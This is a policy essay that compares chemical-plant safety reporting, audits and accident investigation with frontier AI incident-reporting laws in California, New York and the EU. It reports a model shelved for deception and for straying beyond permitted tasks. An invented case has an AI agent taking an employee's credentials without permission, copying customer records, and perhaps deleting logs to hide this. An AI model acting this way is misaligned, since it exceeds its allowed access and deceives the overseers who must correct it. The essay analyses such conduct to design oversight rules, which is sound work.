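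The EPA's 2024 amendments would require a plant that has a reportable accident to have its next compliance audit done by an independent third party. The EPA or a state agency could also require a third-party audit when conditions at a site might lead to a release. The auditor's report would go to the company and a committee of its board, but the rule does not require the operator to send the full text to the EPA. Plants do not have to comply until May 2027, and the EPA's February 2026 proposal would drop the requirement before then. Even if the requirement survives, most plants would get an independent audit only after an accident.

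The PSM standard gives workers and their representatives access to all the information it requires the employer to produce, including equipment inspection records and the hazard analysis. At a covered plant, a union could have asked for the July 2025 report, but only if it knew the report existed. Neumann found that several Longview employees told deputies they had been unaware of any problem with the tank, while others had heard that it had recently failed an inspection.

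Workers at the mill had complained to the state, but about hazards other than the tank that burst. In March 2026 one reported a detached valve handle on an ammonia tank, and in April another described falling chest-deep into a sinkhole full of hot pulp. PBS NewsHour's *Records show history of safety complaints* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to interview workers about these complaints on 26 and 27 May, the day the other tank burst and the day after. By the time inspectors examined the ammonia tank, the company had taken it offline and repaired it. Complaints are least useful for the hidden defects that inspections are meant to find, because a worker can see a broken handle but would need the ultrasound results to know that a steel wall is too thin.

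A worker who faces retaliation for raising a safety concern has only 30 days to file a complaint under the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act. If the Labor Department declines the case, the worker cannot sue the employer directly under that act. Washington State allows 90 days to file. In August 2023, a former Longview employee told the state's Department of Labor & Industries (L&I) that the company had fired him partly for raising concerns about a malfunctioning crane. He had missed the deadline, and L&I found no grounds to excuse the late filing.

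### The safety report in Britain and the EU

European law gives the regulator a much larger role before an accident. The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 covers sites that hold dangerous substances above set amounts and puts the most hazardous sites in an upper tier. Britain applies the same system through its Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). The upper tier for chlorine starts at 25 tonnes, so a plant with a 90-ton railcar of it would be in that tier.

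An upper-tier operator must send the authorities a safety report demonstrating that it has identified its possible major accidents, taken the measures necessary to prevent them, and made the plant's design, operation and maintenance safe and reliable enough. The authority must examine the report and give the operator its conclusions. A new site cannot start up until the operator has received them. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the site, or the dangerous part of it, from operating. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year, but a risk-based programme can set a different interval.

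A European operator therefore has to persuade an official that its maintenance works, not just file the date of the latest inspection. It must also review the report at least every five years and whenever new facts justify it. A finding that a main storage tank is unfit for service would probably justify a review. But the operator initially decides whether a fact is important enough, and the law does not require it to send officials every inspection result.

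A site can also have a safety report and still be seriously neglected. The Buncefield fuel depot north of London was an upper-tier site when a petrol tank overflowed on 11 December 2005 and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. British regulators later found, in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), that the tank's level gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. A separate switch meant to stop an overflow was not working. Staff and contractors knew the gauge kept sticking, but nobody treated this as a warning that the site should be run differently.

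The European rules probably would not have covered G Tank either. Seveso III classifies substances mainly by whether they are toxic, flammable, explosive or harmful to aquatic life, and corrosiveness alone does not bring a substance under the rules. Europe has the better procedure, but like the American rules, it depends on a list.

### What frontier developers must send to California

California's SB 53 requires a large AI developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. No American chemical plant has this duty. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A developer that fails to send a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

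The duty covers a period when outsiders would otherwise know very little. Developers often use a new model in their own research and software work for weeks or months before release. During that time, the model may have access to the company's code and computers, and the public cannot test it. A chemical operator has no comparable duty to send the EPA quarterly updates on how well its safeguards are working.

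The weakness is that the law requires a "summary" without specifying which tests a developer must run on a model in internal use, how bad a result must be before the summary includes it, or how much detail to give. The office also does not have to examine the summary, reply to it or order a change, as a COMAH authority would. If Nippon Dynawave had owed Washington a quarterly summary on these terms, it could truthfully have written that it was monitoring corrosion in a storage tank and had scheduled further inspections. An official who had not seen the contractor's report would have had little reason to worry.

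### Whistleblower protection for AI staff

SB 53's whistleblower clauses are in some ways stronger than those for chemical workers. They protect certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter.

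An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who learns that a model failed a test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. The protection also does not cover outside contractors, and at Longview the people who understood the danger best worked for a contractor.

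Protection against being fired would be of limited use to a contractor such as a testing company, which may lose future contracts if it reports a client to the government. A legal duty to report solves this problem better than a right to report, because clients cannot expect a contractor to stay silent when the law requires it to report.

The EU protects more people, because its whistleblower directive also covers contractors, suppliers and their staff. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe a breach has occurred, so a warning about a danger that the Act does not address may not be protected.

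### Independent audits of frontier developers

California and New York do not require AI developers to carry out even the internal audit that chemical plants must complete every three years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a much more demanding model, in which outside auditors rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to the company's unpublished information. The paper proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

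Giving auditors continuous access would suit AI better than a three-year cycle, and it would let them check whether staff follow the published framework. But they would again lack agreed standards. An inspector can compare the thickness of a tank's wall with a calculated minimum, but there is no such threshold for how much deception in testing makes a model unsafe to use. Auditors could still check simpler things, such as whether the company ran the tests it described and whether anyone overruled the people who ran them.

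The contractor at Longview had enough access to reach the right conclusion, but access alone would not have saved anyone. An audit law should therefore require auditors to send serious findings directly to a regulator at the same time as the client, as Washington's boiler inspectors do with their reports. The voluntary audits that six companies have promised the White House carry no such legal duty.

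### Who had to be told about GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed an account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. Unlike Nippon Dynawave, OpenAI acted on its warning. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

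No law clearly required OpenAI to tell a government about the failed tests. OpenAI did not owe a transparency report under SB 53 because it did not release the model. SB 53 also treats some deception by a model as a critical safety incident, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's amended act had not yet taken effect. The federal testing framework is voluntary, so it did not require OpenAI to tell CAISI about the results.

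European law would have required little more disclosure. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meant for the European market will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, so officials would learn that the model exists. But a company that cancels a release does not have to send the full Model Report.

The most likely legal route for reporting the warning was California's internal-use summary. If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra in its own work and assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, it owed the state a summary of that assessment on its regular schedule. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether this happened. If OpenAI only tested the model and then stopped using it, it may have had nothing to send.

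The problem is still worth reporting even though the company found it and held the model back, which arguably means the system worked. Retiring a model is less final than draining a tank, because the developer still has the weights and can use them for research, build on them or change its mind about release. Other developers may also be training models in similar ways and could benefit from knowing what went wrong. A regulator that hears only about released models will have a misleading picture of how often alignment tests fail.

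### Where AI law requires more, and where it requires less

Regulators receive more information before an accident under AI law than under American chemical law. California receives regular summaries of internal risk, and the European AI Office receives Model Reports from the Code's signatories before release. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and lets California's attorney general penalise a large developer that does not follow its own safety framework. If the standards that GPT-6.1 Astra failed were part of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI could have violated SB 53 by releasing the model. L&I used Nippon Dynawave's own procedures against the company in much the same way.

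AI law is behind chemical safety law on what must follow a bad finding. No AI statute matches the process safety management (PSM) rule that a plant must correct defective equipment before using it again or make it safe in the meantime. Workers at a PSM plant have a right to read their employer's risk assessments, but AI staff have no such general right. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but neither the AI Office nor any American state has to examine a developer's report and give its conclusions before the model goes into use.

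If companies had to report every bad result, regulators could receive thousands of minor findings, and companies might test less or ask their contractors for milder wording. A narrower duty could apply only when a company carries on despite the finding. An operator whose tank was below its minimum thickness would have perhaps 30 days to repair it, lower its liquid level or retire it, and would otherwise have to send the report to the regulator. Similarly, an AI developer whose model failed a safety standard would have to notify the government unless it fixed the model, restricted it or stopped using it.

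Companies would still have a reason to set easy standards for themselves, so the rule would work best alongside outside audits. It would also need a firm definition of what counts as a response, because Nippon Dynawave could have said it was responding when it ordered two more inspections.

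## Reporting an accident to the government

Managers of a chemical plant can often keep a warning private, as those at the Longview mill did, but after an accident they may have to contact three federal bodies within a day. Each body has its own deadline and criteria for what must be reported. Frontier AI developers have similarly overlapping reporting duties in California, New York and Europe.

### The deadlines after a chemical accident

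| Who must be told | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National Response Center | A release of a listed hazardous substance at or above a set amount | Immediately |
| OSHA | A worker's death | 8 hours |
| OSHA | A worker's inpatient hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye | 24 hours |
| CSB | A release that causes a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in property damage | 8 hours |
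| No agency (PSM standard) | An incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release | The company must start its own investigation within 48 hours |

The Coast Guard staffs the National Response Center (NRC), a 24-hour line that forwards reports to other agencies. The amounts that require a call are small (10 pounds for chlorine, 100 for ammonia), and a leak that large must be reported even if it hurts nobody. The 1986 right-to-know law requires equally prompt notice to state and local emergency officials.

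Suppose a hose splits at a private plant at 2 am and releases 500 pounds of chlorine. The manager calls the NRC at 2:20, and at 4:00 a hospital admits a worker who breathed the gas. The company must report to the CSB by 10 am and to OSHA by 4 am the next day, assuming it learns of the admission at once. It must start its own investigation by 2 am two days after the release.

The CSB's rule, *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), lets a company that has already called the NRC about a hazardous release send the board the NRC's reference number within 30 minutes of the call instead of filing a separate report. In this example, a careful manager would send the number by the 2:50 deadline, even though the leak doesn't become reportable to the CSB until the hospital admission more than an hour later.

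### What the CSB asks for

The CSB counts an injury as serious if it leads to death or inpatient admission, so an injury does not trigger a report if an emergency room treats the worker and sends them home. Property damage includes off-site damage and the loss of use of a building or machine.

The rule covers any substance that may cause one of the three kinds of harm, with no list of chemicals and no threshold quantity. The exploding sugar at Louisville therefore counts just as chlorine would. This test is much simpler than those for the PSM standard and the RMP rule. It can be simpler because the duty to report arises only after the harm, when the substance is already known to be dangerous.

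An evacuation alone does not have to be reported to the CSB. An emergency like the one in Garden Grove would be reportable only if someone died or was admitted to a hospital, or if the damage reached $1 million.

The report is short. The company gives its contact details, the location and time, a brief description of the release, the chemicals involved and an estimate of the property damage. It must say whether there was a fire, an explosion, a death, a serious injury or an evacuation order. It gives the amount released and the numbers of dead, injured and evacuated people only if it knows them, and it does not have to explain the cause.

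The Chemical Safety Board's *Accidental Release Reporting* (2020), which explains the final rule, gives a practical reason for requiring companies to report quickly. The computers that control a plant may overwrite their records within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency crews move equipment and turn valves. Investigators want to arrive within a day, before this evidence disappears and witnesses' memories fade. The board estimated that each report would take 15 minutes and that 200 reports a year would cost companies a total of $1,860 in staff time.

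A company can correct its report without penalty for 30 days, and for another 60 if it explains why it could not do so sooner. Failing to report is illegal. The CSB refers suspected violations to the EPA, which can seek administrative, civil or criminal penalties.

### Why the rule took 30 years

In the 1990 law that created the CSB, Congress told the board to write a reporting rule. The board opened in 1998 without one. In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general urged it to write the rule, and in 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, did the same. The board asked for public comments in 2009, received 27, and then published no proposal for ten years.

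The board went without a reporting rule partly because it already learned of accidents from news reports and the NRC, and it could investigate only a small fraction of them anyway. Some companies later argued that a rule would duplicate other reports and divert staff from investigations.

The board checked 1,923 accidents from about ten years and found matching NRC reports for only 253, or 13 percent. Even in those cases, the board had first learned of the accident from the news media 61 percent of the time. Many accidents were never reported to the NRC, partly because a release can kill someone without exceeding the amount that requires a call.

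The environmental group Air Alliance Houston and others sued, and in February 2019 a federal judge ordered the board to issue a final rule within 12 months. The board proposed a rule that December. In response to objections, it extended the reporting deadline from four hours to eight and dropped a broader definition of serious injury. It published the final rule in February 2020, and the rule took effect in March.

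### What companies have reported since

The Chemical Safety Board expected about 200 reports a year. It announced that it had received just over 500 in the rule's first five years, or about 100 a year. The number of accidents may have fallen, but under-reporting is a more likely explanation for much of the gap. The board's earlier count averaged 183 accidents a year that killed someone or put someone in hospital, and the rule also covers accidents that only damage property. But that count relied heavily on first-day news stories, so it may include some accidents that would not have to be reported under the rule.

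Many of the companies involved would not think of themselves as part of the chemical industry. The board's earlier data included 13 accidents at poultry processors, 11 at car repair shops and 10 at gyms and sports centres. *CSB Updates Accidental Release Reporting Data* (Coyle, 2026) compares the reports with news coverage and suggests that some of these owners may never have heard of the CSB. Such ignorance should be a smaller problem in AI, where very few companies train models above the legal thresholds and all of the large ones employ lawyers who keep track of these laws.

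Reports rose to 133 in 2025, according to the trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry. This could mean more accidents or more companies obeying the rule.

The first penalty came in July 2025, more than five years after the rule took effect. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, agreed to pay $45,273 over a natural gas release in San Jose in June 2023 that put an employee in hospital, as reported in E&E News' *EPA touts first-ever deal under accidental toxic release rule*. PG&E told the NRC about the accident the same day and the federal pipeline regulator the following month, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. But it did not tell the CSB in time. The board had advised it to report, according to the CSB's *EPA Reaches First-Ever Accidental Release Rule Settlement with Pacific Gas & Electric* (2025).

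This penalty is a weak deterrent for a large utility. The case also shows a problem with giving each agency its own reporting duty, since a company can report an accident to two agencies and still break the law by not telling a third. A frontier AI developer with reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union could easily make the same mistake. A shared form that sends one report to every relevant office would help both developers and agencies.

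For the first two years, the public could get the reports only through the Freedom of Information Act. The Chemical Safety Board began posting basic data online in July 2022, and since January 2025 it has published four volumes of incident summaries with probable causes. The four volumes cover 94 incidents in total, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB Publishes Volume 4 of Their Incident Reports Series* (2026). The first covers 26 incidents, with five deaths and about $700 million in property damage, according to AIHA's *CSB Releases First Volume of Chemical Incident Reports* (2025). The fourth covers only 13 incidents, but the board reports that they caused more than $1 billion in damage (Chemical Safety Board, 2026).

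The summaries depend on the companies' own investigations, so they are less reliable than the board's full reports. But the board investigates few accidents itself, and without the summaries other plants would learn little from the rest.

### Near misses stay inside the company

The PSM standard covers near misses as well as accidents. If an incident could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, the employer must start investigating as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. At least one member of the investigation team must know the process, and if a contractor's work was involved, the team must include one of the contractor's employees. The team writes a report on what happened, the contributing factors and its recommendations. The employer must then resolve the recommendations, review the report with the workers whose jobs it affects, and keep the report for five years.

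An employer does not have to send its report on a near miss to OSHA, the EPA or the CSB, and its risk management plan does not list near misses. If the same valve design nearly causes a disaster at three companies, each can write a careful report without learning about the near misses at the other two.

The company also decides what counts as a near miss. A duty to investigate near misses helps only if somebody recognises them. At Buncefield, the fuel gauge kept sticking, and nobody recognised this as a near miss.

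When the CSB was writing its rule, one commenter asked it to require reports of near misses. The board refused because it read its statute as covering only releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. It conceded that a large release of a chemical as dangerous as hydrofluoric acid might go unreported if, by luck, it caused none of these harms. Air Alliance made the more modest request that companies send in the investigation reports they already write for OSHA and the EPA. The board declined because those reports would arrive too late to help it decide whether to send a team.

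The refusal was reasonable for a small agency that wanted to know where to send investigators. But it left no agency responsible for collecting near misses and looking for patterns. The board noted that when Congress wants an agency to do this, it says so specifically, as it did for motor vehicle defects. An AI law should likewise state whether reports are for deciding where to send investigators, spotting trends, or both.

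### The incident clauses in the AI laws

CSIS found that many AI frameworks require incident reports, with a flat 72-hour deadline in New York and deadlines that depend on severity in California and Europe. The frameworks differ even more in how they define an incident.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE (New York, from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 |
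|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Access to or theft of model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Close to California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; violations of fundamental rights | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; deception by a model; a fourth trigger requires harm |
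| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; the 24-hour notice goes to a suitable authority, such as the police | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department |
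| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Filed with the office, not published | Officials must protect confidential information | Confidential reporting channel |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, large developers only | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None yet, because the bill is not law |

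Under the European Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved. After the first report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

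These deadlines are long by chemical standards. California allows 15 days, 45 times the CSB's eight hours. The longer period is partly justified, since a worker's death is obvious, while a model's misbehavior may take days to understand. But the CSB requires only the basic facts within eight hours. Evidence can disappear in AI too, when a company deletes old logs or replaces the model, so a 15-day deadline is safe only if the developer must preserve the logs and the model version in the meantime.

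California's requirement of death or injury is a more serious weakness. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53, though it would have to report it within five days under the European Code. The chemical rules are better here because a plant must report a large enough leak to the NRC whether or not it hurts anyone.

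### One invented incident under each law

Suppose a large frontier developer uses an AI agent, built on its own frontier model, to maintain internal software. At 9 am on Monday 1 February 2027, the agent finds an employee's credentials in a file, uses them without permission and copies a database of customer records to another of the company's servers. Staff notice the copying at 9 am on Wednesday 3 February. Nobody outside the company has seen the data, and nobody is hurt. The company sells the model in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice.

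| Law | Must the company report? | Deadline if it must |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | 18 February |
| RAISE | Probably not | 9 am on 6 February |
| EU Code of Practice | Perhaps, if the breach is serious | 8 February |
| FRONTIER Act, if it were in force | Probably, if this counts as loss of control | 9 am on 6 February |

The incident meets none of California's criteria for mandatory reporting. The agent copied customer data, not model weights, and any loss of control caused no death or injury. Using someone else's credentials is not necessarily deception. If the agent had also deleted log entries to hide what it did, that would be deception, but the developer would have to report it only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state might still learn of the incident if the developer chose to mention it in its next confidential summary of internal risks. The result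 is probably the same in New York.

Under European rules, the answer depends on whether the incident counts as "serious". The company could argue that it was not, because the data never left its own servers. An official could reply that an agent that takes credentials once may do so again with worse results. If the breach also violated customers' fundamental rights, a separate deadline of 18 February would apply.

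The FRONTIER Act does not require harm for its loss-of-control trigger, so it would be the most likely of the four to produce a report. But "loss of control" could cover anything from a model escaping onto the internet to an agent opening the wrong folder, and companies would interpret it differently unless the regulator defined it.

Privacy law might require a report sooner than the AI laws. European data protection rules give a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, so that report could be due on the morning of 6 February. California gives companies 30 days to notify residents whose sensitive data someone has acquired without authorisation. It exempts good-faith acquisition by "an employee or agent" for the company's purposes, but it is unclear whether an AI agent would qualify. Officials who receive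 a report under either law would mainly want to know whose data the agent copied, while an AI regulator would want to know why the agent ignored its limits and whether other models do the same.

The example also shows why the chemical reporting deadline would not work unchanged for AI. The CSB counts its eight hours from the release, which would put the deadline at 5 pm on Monday, 40 hours before anyone noticed. AI laws are right to count from discovery, but this gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one that detects problems at once. Reports should therefore give the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that a regulator can see how long detection took.

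Under a rule like the PSM standard, an AI company would have to investigate any incident that could reasonably have led to a catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. None of the American state laws sets a deadline for a developer to start such an investigation. Under the European Code, companies that report a serious incident should include related patterns, such as data on near misses, but they do not have to report a near miss on its own.

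### The case against broad reporting duties

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) argues that governments should define reportable incidents narrowly, using concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and leave near misses and other early warnings mainly to voluntary sharing.

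The group's two main reasons are that broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also fears that companies will share less with each other if telling another company about a problem could trigger a legal duty to report it. The group's members have had an agreement since March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the group credits this with concrete safety improvements.

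These companies have an interest in a narrow rule because they would have to file the reports, but their arguments deserve an answer. Chemical companies made the same argument about noise, warning the CSB of a "flood of data". One industry group predicted thousands of reports a year under the broader definition of serious injury. The board then narrowed the definition, so nobody knows whether that forecast was right. The narrower rule has produced about half the reports the board expected, and its main problem seems to be underreporting.

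The government can also handle a large number of reports if each one is short. The NRC takes about 30,000 calls a year, averaging eight minutes each, which adds up to 4,000 hours on the phone, or about two full-time employees' time. Assessing an AI incident would take longer, but far fewer companies would be reporting.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) tells companies to report doubtful cases. Its *Reporting of Accidental Releases* (2022) says there is no penalty for reporting an accident that turns out not to qualify, while failing to report one that does could lead to enforcement. A company therefore has little reason to spend the first eight hours arguing over whether the law requires a report. This works less well when the definition itself is vague, and the Frontier Model Forum has a point here, because "loss of control" is harder to apply than "death" or "inpatient hospitalisation".

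The group also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies must give the root cause by then. The CSB's rule avoids this by separating the first notice from the explanation, and the European Code does so by providing for later updates and a final report. An AI law could require a notice of a few lines within 72 hours and allow a month or two for the analysis.

A stronger objection is that engineers may write less frankly in a report that a regulator can use against their employer than in a PSM report that stays at the plant. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots and others send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots, generally does not use these reports for enforcement, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

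Anonymity would be weaker in AI, because even a carefully edited report about a model from one of half a dozen companies may identify the company. A reporting system would therefore have to rely more on protection from penalties. A regulator could promise not to fine a company on the basis of its own near-miss report, but remain free to act on evidence from other sources.

Voluntary sharing alone would leave large gaps. The Frontier Model Forum gives no figures on what its members have exchanged, and members have so far shared only with one another. xAI, one of the few developers above the American compute thresholds, is not a member. Neither its engineers nor a government would learn through the Forum that another company's agent had started taking credentials.

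Requiring reports of a short list of harmless but alarming events would answer much of the objection about noise. The list could include the theft of model weights, an agent using access it was not given to reach sensitive systems or data, and any attempt by a model to disable or deceive its monitoring outside a test. The developer in the invented case would then have to report within days, while an incident in which an agent opened the wrong folder and stopped would stay in the company's own records. The list would have to be revised regularly as new kinds of failure appeared.

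## How the Chemical Safety Board investigates and what follows

After a company reports a death, a serious injury or major damage, the CSB decides whether to investigate, and usually does not. It has fewer than 50 employees. Companies reported 133 accidents in 2025, but the CSB has sent teams to an average of only six or seven a year since 1998.

### Choosing an accident

The 1990 law that created the Chemical Safety Board, reprinted in the board's *Legislative Authority*, requires it to investigate any release that kills or seriously injures a member of the public, or that could have caused a number of public deaths or injuries. Read literally, this covers the near-explosion at Garden Grove, but that emergency was not on the board's *Current Investigations* list in September 2026. The board is too small to investigate every accident that meets the test.

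Five of the seven cases on that list involved deaths. They include the Longview tank, an explosives factory in Tennessee and a chemical plant in Institute, West Virginia, where Union Carbide's tank leaked in 1985. The board opened the Longview case the day after the accident but took 17 days to open the Tennessee case, which fell during a 43-day federal government shutdown. Investigators can lose evidence during a delay like that unless someone at the plant has saved a copy of the computer records.

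### From the first visit to the board's vote

Investigators first try to preserve evidence by asking the company to save its control system data and leave damaged equipment in place. Preserving evidence can take months on a large site. At Longview, crews were still dismantling the tank and preserving evidence in late November, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident* (2026).

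Under the 1990 law, investigators who show their credentials and a written notice may enter the site, inspect equipment and files, and take samples. The board can put witnesses under oath and subpoena testimony and documents. It can also order a company that handles extremely hazardous substances to answer written questions by a deadline. Workers and their representatives have the same right to take part in these inspections as in OSHA inspections.

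The team interviews witnesses, studies the plant's safety records and procedures, and sends equipment and chemical samples to independent laboratories. It then works out the causes, sometimes with a logic tree, which resembles the fault tree that engineers use in hazard analysis but starts from an accident that has already happened. At each branch, the investigators ask what had to be true for the event above to occur. If a tank overflowed, someone was filling it, too little was draining out and no alarm stopped the filling. They then ask why the alarm failed, why nobody had repaired it and who decided the repair could wait. An investigation that stopped at the operator who filled the tank would probably lead only to retraining.

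Staff draft the findings and recommendations in consultation with board members, and may confer with plant managers, workers, unions and other authorities. The members then vote on the report, in writing or at a public meeting, and the board publishes it. The board addresses each recommendation to a named recipient, and staff track the recipient's response until the members vote to close the recommendation.

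### Independence, fines and lawsuits

The law provides for five board members with technical expertise. The president appoints them for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No agency may demand to review a report before the board publishes it, and no court may review it afterwards. The board must send a copy of each budget request to Congress at the same time as it sends the request to the White House.

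Congress wanted this separation because regulators have a stake in what an investigation finds. AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025) quotes the Senate's reasoning at the time, which was that an agency that both writes rules and investigates accidents is unlikely to "be quick to acknowledge that existing requirements were insufficient". Such an agency also tends to look for violations of its existing rules and to neglect causes it cannot punish.

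The board cannot issue citations or fines, which should make witnesses more candid. But the law that sets the board's powers also makes its records available to the EPA, the Labor Department, Congress and the public, except for information that would seriously harm a company's competitive position. A manager's frank answer can therefore still reach OSHA, which is part of the Labor Department.

The law also bars anyone from using the board's conclusions, findings or recommendations in a suit for damages. The board can therefore write that a company ignored a warning without deciding a lawsuit over the same accident, which gives the company less reason to fight over the wording. An injured worker's lawyer can still obtain the same maintenance records and question the same managers, and the clause does not mention criminal cases.

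The EPA and the Secretary of Labor must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 180 days and state whether they will act. They may decline or do only part of what the board asked, but they must give reasons. The requirement sets no penalty for a late answer. It does not apply to companies, trade associations or states, which can ignore the board's recommendations.

### The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery

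On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, killed 15 people and injured 180. The Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) puts the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion. Officials ordered 43,000 people to stay indoors, and the blast damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away.

Operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let liquid out was closed. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. It showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

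The liquid spilled over into a pipe that ran from the top of the tower down to its relief valves. As the pipe filled, the pressure at the valves roughly tripled and they opened for six minutes. They discharged into a drum with an open stack and no flare to burn what came out. Liquid shot from the stack, fell to the ground and formed a flammable cloud. An idling pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited it. The 15 people killed were all contractors working in or around temporary trailers. BP had placed the trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum to support maintenance on a neighbouring unit.

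| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2005 | CSB investigators arrive |
| 17 August 2005 | Urgent recommendation to BP's board of directors |
| 25 October 2005 | Urgent recommendations on where to put trailers |
| 27 October 2005 | Investigators present preliminary findings in public |
| 31 October 2006 | Recommendations on drums with open stacks |
| 16 January 2007 | The independent panel on BP's refineries reports |
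| 20 March 2007 | The board approves its final report, 5–0, at a public meeting in Texas City |

Investigators conducted 370 interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, tested the instruments and examined computer records from five years of earlier start-ups. In more than three-quarters of those start-ups, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. The operators let it rise much higher on 23 March, but they were following a habit that managers had never corrected, so blaming them alone would have explained little.

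The CSB made a recommendation to BP before finishing its investigation. In July, a pipe failure at the same refinery caused $30 million in damage, and another accident followed on 10 August. A week later, the CSB urged BP's directors to convene an independent panel to examine the company's safety management and its oversight of its North American refineries. BP agreed, and former Secretary of State James Baker chaired the panel.

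The Baker panel examined process safety at all five of BP's American refineries, not the cause of the Texas City explosion, and found significant problems at every one. An investigation confined to Texas City could not have shown that the other refineries had problems too. The panel concluded that BP relied too heavily on injury rates, which had distorted its view of the risk of a major accident, and that the directors had not ensured that managers ran an effective process safety system. But BP had strong reasons to accept the panel after three serious accidents in five months, so the case does not show how companies respond under less pressure.

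The American Petroleum Institute (API), whose standards many refineries use, accepted the recommendation on trailers and published new guidance in 2007. The guidance could help every refinery that follows it, including those that had never had an accident.

### What BP and OSHA already knew

BP had received many warnings. The stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents, three of which were missing from every company database. In 1992, OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe but withdrew the citation in a settlement. Amoco, which then owned the refinery, replaced the drum with similar equipment in 1997. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

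Maintenance was also underfunded. In 1999, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent, and Texas City nearly did. Staff found a thinned pipe but left it unrepaired, and in 2004 it failed and caused a fire. Managers later did much the same with the tank at Longview. Texas City managers also knew before the fatal start-up that the tower's gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty.

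The refinery's leaders were unusually frank about the danger. In November 2004 they showed supervisors a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work". A safety survey two months later reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would likely be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

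Yet the refinery's injury rate was about a third of the industry average. BP's executives considered intervening further but decided against it because that rate had improved, and they raised the site's bonus scores. The injury rate mostly reflected everyday accidents and was a poor measure of the tower's condition.

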